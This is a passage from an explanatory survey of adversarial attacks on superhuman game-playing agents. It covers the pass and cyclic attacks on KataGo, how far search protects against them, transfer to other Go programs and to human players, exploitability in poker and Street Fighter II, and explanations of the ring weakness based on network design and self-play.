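Another commenter pointed out that the policy network is meant to suggest moves to the search, and that even a brief search would check the result of both players passing. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reportedly found that a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. Wang and colleagues found that stopping the attack took slightly more search. When the victim used eight visits, the pass-adversary won 15% of games, or 88% when its own search simulated the victim's exactly. At 16 visits, even the exact simulation won only 8%, and at 32 or more, neither version worked.

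With KataGo's search switched off, almost any bad player could also have exposed the weakness under these rules, without being trained as an adversary. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board, and passed whenever a pass would win, won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game to a script that played random legal moves anywhere on the board.

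### The patch and the renewed attack

According to the project's page on the *Pass attack*, the team patched KataGo so that later adversaries would not get stuck on the same trick. The patched program may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory enclosed by its own *pass-alive* groups. Under KataGo's official rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

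The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits.

The patch did create a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called *seki*, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program often cannot pass, so it has to destroy its own position. Wang and colleagues discovered this when an adversary that had started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such standoffs. The adversary consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original. Any later success against the patched program therefore needed checking against the unpatched one.

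They then repeated the attack with a longer curriculum. The new adversary trained against eleven KataGo networks in turn without search, starting with a very weak one, and then against Latest with search, which increased in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits.

The adversary's methods changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating Latest when Latest played without search. It did this by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, in positions with many scattered stones that KataGo could capture. From about 270 million steps, its main method was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then capture it. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that became inescapable more moves before the capture. The final version, trained for 545 million steps, is called the *cyclic-adversary*.

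### One game in outline

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, annotated a typical game for the project's page *Game analysis*. In that game, a version of the adversary from late in training played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing KataGo's side would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of four stones, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it kept close to the edges, and KataGo took control of the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many moves there.

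At move 74, the adversary started to use the "dead" stones. KataGo had to play around them, and over about the next hundred moves its stones joined into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary built a second wall around the outside, so the ring had enemy stones on both sides and was running out of liberties.

KataGo could have saved the ring, and won by a large margin, at any time before move 189. Pelrine thinks that any human of KataGo's usual strength would have found the saving moves easily, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them too. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

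KataGo's estimates may not reflect the error until late in a game. In another game, this time with 4,096 visits, it estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250, and more than 99% by move 254. The estimate collapsed again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

When the trap fails, the adversary usually has no other way to win. It has given away most of the board to set up the capture, so its losses in the sample of games on the project's *Cyclic attack* page range from 127.5 to 282.5 points.

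### How much protection does search give?

In all the games below, the adversary searched with 600 visits per move. The patched rows refer to KataGo with the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
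| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does at least as well against the original program as against the patched one, so it is not exploiting a side effect of the patch. It wins by capturing stones, not by passing. Captured stones are removed from the board under any rules, so the objection about scoring rules does not apply.

The figures for heavy search are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million. The difference between the two could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. Wang and colleagues also had to split KataGo's search across 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective. KataGo might have done a little better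 with the same visits in sequence. However, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, which is too long for most people.

To test whether more search corrects the error, Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits, each at the last moment when it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. But these games came from an older adversary that had never trained against more than 256 visits. The finished adversary's traps are harder to detect because KataGo must look further ahead. In 25 of this adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 of the older games.

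The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary while searching with one million visits, and had KataGo search them again with one billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came from games in which a large search had already failed, they are weak evidence of how often a billion visits would fail over a whole match. But the result makes it unlikely that faster hardware alone will remove the weakness.

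Search made KataGo much harder to beat, as Gleave had expected, but it didn't prevent the attack. Gleave, McLean and colleagues reported that the adversary needed about 200 million training steps to beat KataGo reliably without search, and another 300 million to do so when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

### Losing to a beginner

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the finished adversaries himself. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. Stronger evidence comes from a public Go server, where the team ran the cyclic-adversary for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

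These results complete a non-transitive cycle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. General skill therefore cannot explain the adversary's wins. The effect of extra search also supports this conclusion. Strong programs normally improve when they search more, but the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing beyond that.

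The human test was flawed because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and people reply differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the human would have changed much, because the adversary also does badly against some other KataGo networks. That is a conjecture, and an adversary trained against one particular novice would presumably beat that novice. The test still shows that this adversary is weak at Go in general, and the argument depends only on that.

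The adversary's training history may help explain why a weak player can survive where KataGo does not. Midway through training, as the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, its win rate against the weakest one fell. The team's analysis suggests that the weak network survived by luck rather than by understanding the trap better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

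### What did the attack cost?

The 0.13% figure belongs to the pass-adversary and should not be used for the attack that beats KataGo with search. The cyclic-adversary cost about a hundred times as much:

| Training run | V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Wins against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | None expected, since the patch stops it |
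| Cyclic-adversary, early version | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| Cyclic-adversary, later version | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| Cyclic-adversary, finished | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

For an attack on KataGo at superhuman strength, the fairest estimate of the compute needed is probably 7.6% of what was used to train KataGo. The second half of the adversary's training raised its win rate by less than two percentage points at 4,096 visits, though that training was largely against deeper search and may have helped more there. All the compute percentages are, if anything, slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues could only put a lower bound on the compute used to train KataGo.

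Most of the computation used to train the adversary went on running its victim, KataGo. The finished cyclic-adversary had played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but it had used 14% as much computation, because towards the end of training KataGo was searching many thousands of positions before each move. Giving a program more search therefore also increases the computation needed to attack it.

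KataGo's training used so much compute that 14% of it is still about six years of work for a single GPU. The original KataGo of 2019 overtook ELF OpenGo, itself a superhuman program, after only 513 GPU-days, so the compute used for the cyclic-adversary could have trained that KataGo four times over. None of the four would probably have won 97% of its games against Latest. Exploiting the weakness therefore took much less compute than outplaying Latest at ordinary Go would have, but it was still out of reach for a hobbyist with one GPU.

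The figures also leave out the project's other training runs, including the one for the adversary that exploited the patch. But the cyclic attack only had to be discovered once. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine could carry it out without a computer's help.

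## Do other strong agents have the same weakness?

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from games against KataGo, but the idea of surrounding a ring of stones isn't specific to that program. Researchers can test how widely the weakness is shared through *zero-shot transfer*, in which an adversary plays a victim it never trained against. A high win rate shows that the two victims share a weakness, but a low one is harder to interpret, because the new victim may not have the weakness or the adversary may be fitted too closely to the old victim.

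### Other versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against Latest and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained on, at every level of search they tried. The result for the adversary trained on Latest is more telling, because it won less often against the earlier network even though that network is a weaker player.

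Such fitting can go so far that an adversary loses most of its games to a victim even more prone to the weakness it exploits. For much of its training, the pass-adversary beat both networks in over 90% of games, but its win rate against the earlier one later fell to around 22%. The earlier network could still lose by an early pass. Without search, it lost every game to a script that placed stones at random.

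The cyclic-adversary transferred well from Latest to that same earlier network, but not to the weakest one. It had trained on boards from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19 but won only on those of at least 12 × 12, the same sizes on which it builds its ring.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues then tried the cyclic-adversary on two other Go programs that had learned by self-play. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so both were probably superhuman.

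The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the difference between the two programs could be due to chance. The rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary plays ordinary Go at a novice level.

A likely cause of the adversary's lower win rate against Leela Zero is that its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it planned around moves that Leela Zero often didn't make. Search depth doesn't explain the difference, because the same adversary won 82% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched a million positions per move, 25 times Leela Zero's limit. Repeating the Leela Zero games with the adversary using Leela Zero's network to predict replies would show how much of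 the difference comes from bad predictions.

In Go, the trained adversary transferred badly, contrary to the common expectation that an attack on one policy network transfers easily to another trained on the same task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier research as evidence for this expectation, but it does not test its own attack on victims trained by other algorithms, leaving that to future work.

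### When a person carries out the attack

Pelrine did far better than the network he had learned from. On KGS, a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone unconnected with the project and the strongest program available there at the time. With so few games, the 95% interval for his win rate is wide, from about 68% to nearly 100%, but a human playing normal Go could not win even 68% of games against this program.

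He also won when he gave the program three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

Pelrine follows the adversary's plan, which involves an inner group, a ring around it and a second wall outside the ring. Pelrine also keeps enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

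He beat Leela Zero this way while it was searching 100,000 visits per move. By move 61 he had placed the inner group, and at move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to start the encirclement. By move 156 he had surrounded the ring. Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the encircling groups, but it didn't detect the danger in time and resigned at move 199. He also beat KataGo at the same search level. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

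So Leela Zero has the weakness, although it won 94% of its games against the trained adversary. It would have seemed nearly safe from those games alone.

The idea transfers to other programs much better than the network does because Pelrine doesn't need to predict each program's next move. He only has to expect that it will neglect the ring for long enough, and he can change his timing when it replies unexpectedly. He is also a strong player who, unlike the adversary, can play well elsewhere on the board. His results therefore depend on both the trick and his skill at Go, and a beginner who knew the trick might do much worse. But skill alone can't explain them, since players far better than Pelrine lose to these programs.

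Pelrine had no access to JBXKata005's weights or its network's outputs, and no large collection of its games. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack against an open-source system and then use it against a closed one.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, and all learned by self-play. Their shared weakness could come from either. (The next section takes up a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network.)

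### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

Trying an existing attack on other agents can reveal only weaknesses already found elsewhere. To learn whether those agents have weaknesses of their own, researchers have to search each one separately.

Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, at Go. They worked independently of the KataGo team, but their method is very similar. In both attacks, the adversary's search takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy network. In the actual games, AlphaZero searched normally, with 800 simulations per move (a simulation is much the same as a visit).

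They attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in what the value network learned to predict. In the standard version it was the final result, and in the other it was the program's own estimate 25 steps later.

| Version of AlphaZero | Wins when the two play each other | Wins for the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | about 20% |
| 25-step estimates | 77% | about 40% |

The stronger of the two agents was twice as easy to exploit, so a developer who chose between them the usual way, by playing them against each other, would have picked the more vulnerable one.

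Timbers and colleagues then trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and moving up through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to 800. They reported a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations, and the lower figure is safer to quote for the program at full strength. On either reading, the 20% and 40% in the table were low mostly because the first attackers were poorly trained.

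Wang and colleagues estimated the AlphaZero victim's strength on the human scale in several ways, and the estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to almost level with the top player. KataGo at ten million visits is far stronger, so the AlphaZero result adds a second victim but not a stronger one. The attackers without a curriculum trained for 100,000 learning steps, compared with AlphaZero's 800,000, so they probably didn't win by being better at Go in general. Only a check for non-transitivity would settle this.

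### Poker programs that would lose less by folding

Poker researchers were measuring the worst-case performance of programs before anyone attacked a Go program. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards and bet over four rounds, while five shared cards appear on the table. "No-limit" means a player can bet any number of chips, which gives the game more than $10^{160}$ decision points.

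The programs came from an annual competition. None of them could store a strategy for the full game, so their makers grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed a near-equilibrium for this smaller game. During play, the programs translated each real situation into the closest one in the smaller game.

Lisý and Bowling's attacker, *local best response*, doesn't learn anything. It can ask the victim's program what it would do with any hand, and it uses the answers to work out what the victim is holding. It starts with every possible pair of cards $h$ equally likely. When the victim takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the victim would have done that with it,

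$$p(h) \leftarrow p(h)\,\sigma(s, h, a),$$

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It then values each possible raise on the assumption that there will be no more betting afterwards. If the pot holds $P$ chips, the attacker needs $c$ chips to call, the victim folds to a raise of $a$ chips with probability $f$, and the attacker wins with probability $w$ when the victim stays in, the raise is worth

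$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\bigl[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\bigr].$$

Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the attacker has nothing to call. If it bets 10, the victim folds 40% of the time and calls the rest, and the attacker wins 45% of the hands in which the victim calls. The bet is worth $4 + 0.6 \times (9 - 5.5) = 6.1$ chips. If the attacker would win 55% of hands by checking, checking is worth 5.5 chips, so it bets.

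The results below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. In both columns, the attacker could choose from 56 bet sizes.

| Program | Loss when the attacker bets from the first round | Loss when the attacker waits until the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
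| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Yet in the 2016 competition, the margin in each match between the top three programs was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 there but was more exploitable, the same reversal as with the two versions of AlphaZero.

The difference between the two columns shows that an attack can fail because of how the attacker plays, even when the victim is weak. An attacker that bets from the start commits its chips before it has much information about the victim's hand, or makes the victim fold too early. If Lisý and Bowling had used only that attacker, they would have concluded that both versions of Hyperborean did better than folding. They also tested a program that didn't group hands but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes.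 The attacker lost 536 per hand when it kept to those sizes, although an exact calculation showed that the best possible opponent under the same restriction would have won 90. The attacker won 2,403 per hand when it could use more bet sizes and waited until the third round to bet.

Timbers and colleagues also ran their learning attacker against a reconstruction of Slumbot, which Slumbot's author helped them configure. The attacker had no built-in knowledge of poker and won 1,259 per hand. Slumbot would have lost less by folding every hand. But Lisý and Bowling's method, limited to a few bet sizes, won more than three times as much from the original program, 4,020 per hand. A general-purpose attacker can evidently miss most of a weakness that a specialised one finds.

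The poker programs didn't use neural networks, and most of their exploitability came from grouping hands. The 2014 Hyperborean lost just as heavily when the attacker used only bet sizes from the program's own small game, so unfamiliar bets weren't the main problem. Like KataGo, these programs have a gap between average and worst-case play, but the cause is different. The attack also requires the victim's betting probabilities for hands it isn't holding, which someone with a copy of the program can see but an opponent at the table can't.

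### Exploiters in Street Fighter II

More recently, Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the video game Street Fighter II from the screen image, with both sides playing as Ryu. Ding then froze the highest-rated agent from each training method and trained a PPO opponent, called an exploiter, against it. At an equilibrium, the exploiter would win half the time. Each pair of figures below is for an agent playing on the left and one playing on the right.

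| Training method | Opponents during training | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League training | A population that includes agents trained to beat the main ones | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | Past opponents, weighted by an equilibrium among them | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | Past opponents, all equally likely | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
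| Independent PPO | The current opponent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | The current opponent, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |

On the left side, the league-trained agent is rated about 600 points above the agent trained by fictitious self-play. With a gap that large, the higher-rated agent would normally win about 97% of games between the two. Against a dedicated exploiter, however, the league-trained agent's win rate was only six percentage points higher than the other agent's.

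This is weaker evidence about *strong* agents than the Go and poker results. The game's built-in opponent, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, beat most of the agents, so an exploiter may have won partly by playing better in general. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks. A weakness to such a simple tactic is not very partner-specific. The experiment does show that beating the rest of a population, even one that includes exploiters, doesn't bring an agent close to equilibrium.

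### Later ways to build an adversary

Since the first robot experiments, most work on attack methods has tried to give the adversary more guidance than a reward for winning. Bui and colleagues train a second network, the imitator, to copy the victim's behaviour while the adversary is learning. The adversary uses the imitator's predictions to anticipate what the victim will do in situations that have seldom come up. In another version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, so that the adversary practises against something tougher than the real victim. They report more wins and draws than earlier attacks achieved in the same four robot games.

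In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) have a language model write several reward functions for the adversary as code. A separate adversary trains briefly on each. A second language model compares the training records and picks the best reward function, which the first model uses to write the next batch. For humanoid sumo, the resulting rewards included a penalty for tilting and a bonus for unbalancing the victim.

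Their method then looks for *critical states*, moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most damage. In those states the adversary earns an extra reward for changing the victim's next action a great deal while changing what the victim observes only slightly. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than previous methods. (The victims here are ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, and attacks on language models themselves come later.)

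*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game settings in which the victim does badly. It needs no adversary and no training, so it is fast and applies to many kinds of agent. But an ordinary player can't choose the setting, so a bad result in an arranged position doesn't show that an opponent could steer a real game there.

Because attack methods have improved, earlier measurements probably understated how exploitable the victims were. The improvements are weaker evidence of how common such weaknesses are, especially when researchers keep testing the methods on the same simulated robots. Published results may also make the weaknesses look more common than they are, since a search that finds nothing is less likely to be published.

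### Where strength and low exploitability go together

Training can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, an agent that learned by self-play to play Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which players bluff about the combined contents of everyone's hidden hands. In a reduced three-player game, attackers trained to exploit Solly earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version, saved after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later versions.

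That is a large improvement, and it came from self-play alone. But the attackers still made a profit, and some of the decline may reflect their own limits, since they were small networks with three layers of 64 units. Solly became less exploitable by this kind of attacker, but the result doesn't show how well a better one would do.

Two-player *limit* hold'em provides a much stronger counterexample. It uses the same cards as the no-limit game, but fixes the bet sizes and the maximum number of raises. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a strategy, known as Cepheus, whose exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

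They chose their target by imagining a person who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of a single game varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. At the end of that lifetime, luck could still hide an average gain of up to

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per game, at 95% confidence. Cepheus is just below this threshold, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

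Their algorithm, CFR+, is itself a form of self-play. At every decision point it keeps a running total, called *regret*, of how much more each action would have earned than the strategy actually in use. After each round of play it updates the regret $R(a)$ of action $a$ by the latest difference $r(a)$, never letting the total fall below zero, and then chooses actions in proportion to their regrets:

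$$R(a) \leftarrow \max\bigl(R(a) + r(a),\, 0\bigr), \qquad p(a) = \frac{R(a)}{\sum_b R(b)}.$$

The agent becomes more likely to take actions that would have worked against its current opponent, and the opponent then adjusts in the same way. In a two-player zero-sum game, this process approaches an equilibrium, so self-play doesn't necessarily leave an agent with hidden weaknesses.

Unlike KataGo's training, CFR+ goes through the entire game on every iteration. It therefore covers every decision point, including those the players happen not to reach, and doesn't need a neural network to estimate how to play there from similar situations. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines, or about 900 years on a single processor core, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

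Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability figure by finding the best possible opponent's result over the whole game, using shortcuts that rely on the structure of poker. It is therefore an upper bound on the damage an opponent can do. The other figures in this section are the winnings of trained attackers, which give only a lower bound.

Limit hold'em has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, few enough for researchers to solve the game and check how exploitable the solution is. Exact methods have also worked for Connect Four and checkers. Go has around $10^{170}$ positions, too many for anyone to compute an equilibrium strategy or the exact exploitability of a program like KataGo.

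## Why do agents that win against almost everyone have these weaknesses?

The algorithm that solved limit hold'em could visit every decision point in the game. A Go program trains on only a minute fraction of the possible positions and has to generalise to the rest. In self-play, these are the positions that two copies of the same player tend to create. If neither copy steers towards some kind of position, neither gets practice at it, however many games they play.

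Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover, so the remaining ones should lie in positions the program rarely reaches in self-play. The cyclic attack fits that description because a player who sets it up has to give away most of the board, and would lose to an opponent that defends properly.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure, though. KataGo plays well in many positions it has never seen, so an explanation must also account for why its other experience doesn't carry over to rings.

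### Counting around a ring

In an online discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu proposed a mechanism based on how a convolutional network processes the board. In each layer, every point combines information from itself and the points right next to it, so information from the far end of a group of stones moves only one point per layer.

Wu thinks the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the group. If the total arriving at a stone from the east is three, and the stone has one more liberty to the north, the total passed on to the west is four. Another total travels from west to east in the same way. In a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, every total reaches an end, and the count is correct. A ring has no end, so the totals can keep circulating and include the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones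 with six liberties, a total would go around twice in forty steps, and the network could count twelve liberties instead of six. KataGo would then evaluate a group as safe when it was about to die.

A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted. According to Wu, that takes more memory and is harder to learn, while the simple running total works in more than 99.9% of natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common but cause no trouble because they fit within a few layers. Large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and a notable case comes up in professional play only every few years. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, added that the group often survives even then, so there is little training pressure on the network to learn a better method.

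His best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. He also tested three other independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

Further support came from KataGo's public training run, after it began using positions with rings as the starting point for a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically. Because the same kind of network improved once it had examples, a lack of them seems to have been a large part of the problem, but this doesn't show that the network had been double-counting. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation,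 convolution combined with scarce data, but said he had no direct confirmation of the counting mechanism.

### Does the fault lie in the type of network?

Wu did not know whether a *transformer* would do better. Each layer of a transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board directly, so a count doesn't have to pass gradually along the stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small square patches. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and search, and trained the new network from scratch for 563 GPU-days on games it played against itself.

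They estimate that the transformer was just below the highest rating any human had ever reached when it used 32,768 visits per move, and above it at 65,536. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes three games the transformer played against professionals at the larger setting. It won two and lost the third after misplaying a notoriously complicated corner opening. KataGo had also misplayed that opening until its developers added positions from it to KataGo's training. The transformer's training didn't include those positions, and self-play had apparently left a similar gap in both programs.

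The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The new version still relies entirely on capturing a ring. In a sample of its games on the website, it won by between 61.5 and 121.5 points and lost by between 100.5 and 267.5. Pelrine also beat the transformer with his own cyclic attack.

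Including the training it inherited, the adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times as many as the transformer it attacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists in transformers, but weak evidence of how much compute it would take to attack one from scratch.

As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as they got stronger.

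The adversary also beat the 16-layer transformer on 13 × 13 boards, and the team constructed an 11 × 11 position that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. These results count against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring that spans much of a 19 × 19 board. If that were the problem, the transformer should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter.

The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, and the website concludes that this rules out convolution as the root cause. Convolution may still make the weakness worse, since the convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size but still got some wrong. They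 leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. KataGo has since added support for transformers, so researchers could repeat the test on a far stronger one.

Wu's original argument gave a reason to expect convolutional networks in particular to count by running totals, based on a restriction that transformers don't have. A transformer might still learn this shortcut, because any learner tends to pick up a simple rule that nearly always works.

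Wu's later account puts less weight on convolution. He points out that rings come in a vast number of kinds. They differ in size, in whether they contain an *eye* (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive) and how big it is, and in whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided. The surrounding groups can have few or many liberties, and there can be another ring inside the first. Just five features with four possibilities each would make 1,024 combinations, and many of these may need different responses.

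Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Wu thinks the network doesn't generalise well enough from these fights to fights involving rings, so it misjudges some rings that people consider simple. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and once it is winning it has little incentive to look for others.

### What happens inside KataGo

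In games that KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured this error as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the side that actually won. The error is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error stayed well above its usual self-play level until some 40 or 50 moves from the end. KataGo's value network therefore does not detect the danger when KataGo leaves the ring undefended, so the search has little basis for exploring defensive moves.

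The adversary's estimates change more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident. Its network is also convolutional, like KataGo's, but it has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and it trained on games full of rings. If it evaluates these positions better than KataGo does, the difference probably comes from its training games, since it has no advantage in size or design. In four of the ten adversary losses that the team's Go expert examined, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. Sometimes this was mainly because it predicted KataGo's reply wrongly, but the team thinks it may also evaluate some rings wrongly itself.

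To find where KataGo's misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations in pairs of nearly identical positions. One pair differed only in the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but did not change the best move, the winning side or the safety of any group. KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

The activations in layer 25 were fairly similar for the two positions. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 *channels* (grids with one number for each point on the board) differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in other pairs of positions, including one that the team had constructed by hand, but not when the ring was already broken in both positions. They also stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on rings, giving both the same ring position.

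This supports Wu's finding that KataGo is reacting to the ring itself, much as the masking test showed that the robot runner was reacting to its opponent's posture. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the team examined only a few pairs and didn't work out what the channels compute. The version trained on rings began to differ from KataGo around layer 16 and clearly differed by layers 21 and 22, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier mistake, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would be to alter the suspect channels and see whether KataGo then judged rings correctly.

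### Self-play in a game with cycles

Convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may have little incentive to explore, and can settle into habits that work only against itself.

There is a theoretical reason to suspect self-play as well. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function $\phi(v, w)$, which is positive when agent $v$ beats agent $w$ and negative when it loses. They call the game *transitive* if every agent has a rating $f$ such that

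$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

Elo ratings assume this when $\phi$ is the logarithm of the odds of winning. In a transitive game, the results around any loop of three agents must cancel out:

$$\phi(A,B) + \phi(B,C) + \phi(C,A) = 0.$$

The three terms therefore can't all be positive. But they are all positive for the adversary, KataGo and a novice, so no set of ratings can describe these results. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a looser definition, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, but Go doesn't meet that definition either.

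In a *cyclic* game, the other extreme, every agent's wins and losses balance out over the whole set of possible agents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play works well on the transitive part, where an agent that beats its predecessor is better against everyone, but on the cyclic part the new agent may be better only against its predecessor.

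Their *disc game* shows how this goes wrong. An agent is a point in a disc, and

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

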